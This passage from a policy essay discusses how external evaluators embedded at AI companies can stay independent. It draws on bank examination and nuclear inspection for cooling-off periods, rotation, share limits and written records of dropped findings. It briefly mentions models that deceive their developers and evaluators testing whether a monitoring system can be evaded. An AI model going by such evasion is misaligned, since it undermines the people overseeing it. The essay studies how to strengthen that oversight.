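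Evaluators' friends inside a company are likely to be its safety researchers, who may want problems to come out. Sympathy with them may bias evaluators less than sympathy with managers who want to release a model on time. The greater danger may be that evaluators and researchers share the same assumptions. If everyone involved worries most about models that deceive their developers, for example, they may neglect a simpler failure, such as an alarm that nobody reads. Evaluators with backgrounds in security, accident investigation or auditing would help, even if they needed specialists to explain the models.

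The most basic difference is that an AI company can withdraw evaluators' access by declining to renew an agreement, whereas the law requires a plant owner or a bank to let its overseers in. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company end an assessment before the evaluators published anything. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company stop the evaluation if the findings were bad.

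Public promises give evaluators some protection, because a company that sent them away would have to explain why. Transluce's right to report refused requests also helps. But these protections depend on people outside the company noticing and caring. METR acknowledged the pressure to stay welcome after the Hugging Face investigation, and only a legal right of access would largely remove it.

### Capture among AI evaluators

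An evaluator who impresses an AI company may hope for a job there, as a bank examiner may hope for one at a bank. Cooling-off periods are a familiar answer, and the federal rule for senior bank examiners uses one to protect their independence from the bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues propose a temporary ban on joining competitors, which is meant to protect the company's secrets. If that were the only restriction, an evaluator could go straight to work for the company they had just assessed, and might have an extra reason to please it.

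A ban on both would protect evaluators' independence and companies' secrets, but the AI industry is so small that an evaluator might have to stay away from every leading company for a year, whereas a bank examiner can usually find work at another bank. Some good candidates would refuse the job unless the evaluation organisation or a public fund paid them for that year.

Limits on share ownership, like the OCC's, would transfer more easily. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This matters more because AI companies may soon go public at very high valuations. Former employees who become evaluators may already own shares in their old company, so they would have to sell them or evaluate a different company.

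Rotation is the usual way to keep inspectors from adopting the outlook of the company they inspect, but it would work badly at AI companies. An OCC examiner can move between about 20 large banks, and a resident inspector can move to any of dozens of plants. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and in late 2026 just two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had embedded evaluators. An evaluator rotated out of one would therefore go straight to its competitor, which is what the companies fear. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included a ban on working inside two companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban evidently applies to individuals rather than organisations.

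Evaluation organisations could instead rotate people out of the company. An evaluator might spend a year at Anthropic and the next doing research in METR's own offices while a colleague took over. This would bring in a fresh perspective without sending anyone to a competitor, but the field may not have enough qualified people. It would also do little about friendships outside work, since evaluators and company staff may meet at the same conferences and parties wherever they are working. Evaluators could disclose close ties, as resident inspectors must, but a rule against socialising would be very hard to follow in a community this small.

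The NRC gets a second opinion at each plant by posting at least two resident inspectors. OpenAI has admitted four organisations, but they mostly study different subjects, so one may have little basis for challenging another's conclusions. OpenAI could give two of them the same question and let each publish its own answer. That would cost more, but it would make a shared mistake less likely, especially if the two had different backgrounds.

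Evaluators who can run their own tests should be less dependent on the company's explanations than bank examiners are. METR's researcher could try to get past the monitoring system directly, while a bank examiner often has to ask how a risk control works. Evaluators still need staff to tell them which systems exist and what has changed. Reuters reported that the companies were also considering having employees watch evaluators work. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a secret but might also make other employees afraid to talk.

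Comparing several companies would help too, as horizontal examinations do at banks. METR did something similar in early 2026, when it sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A strict ban on sharing information between teams at different companies would make such comparisons much harder. As a compromise, the teams could be allowed to share conclusions about safety practices but not technical secrets.

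The last pressure comes from evaluators' own managers. The head of an evaluation organisation has a stronger reason to be cautious than managers at the New York Fed had, because the organisation could lose its access, and perhaps its standing with other companies, over one harsh report. Working outside the company's offices would not remove this pressure. The layers of review that GAO recommended for the OCC would not remove it either if the reviewers worked for the same organisation and shared its interest in being invited back.

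Evaluation organisations could adopt, with little effort, a version of the OCC's rule that examiners explain dropped findings in writing. They could record which findings they dropped or softened, and why, and let an outside reviewer read the record. A researcher who disagreed with a decision could also add a signed dissent to the public report, subject to the same redactions as the rest.
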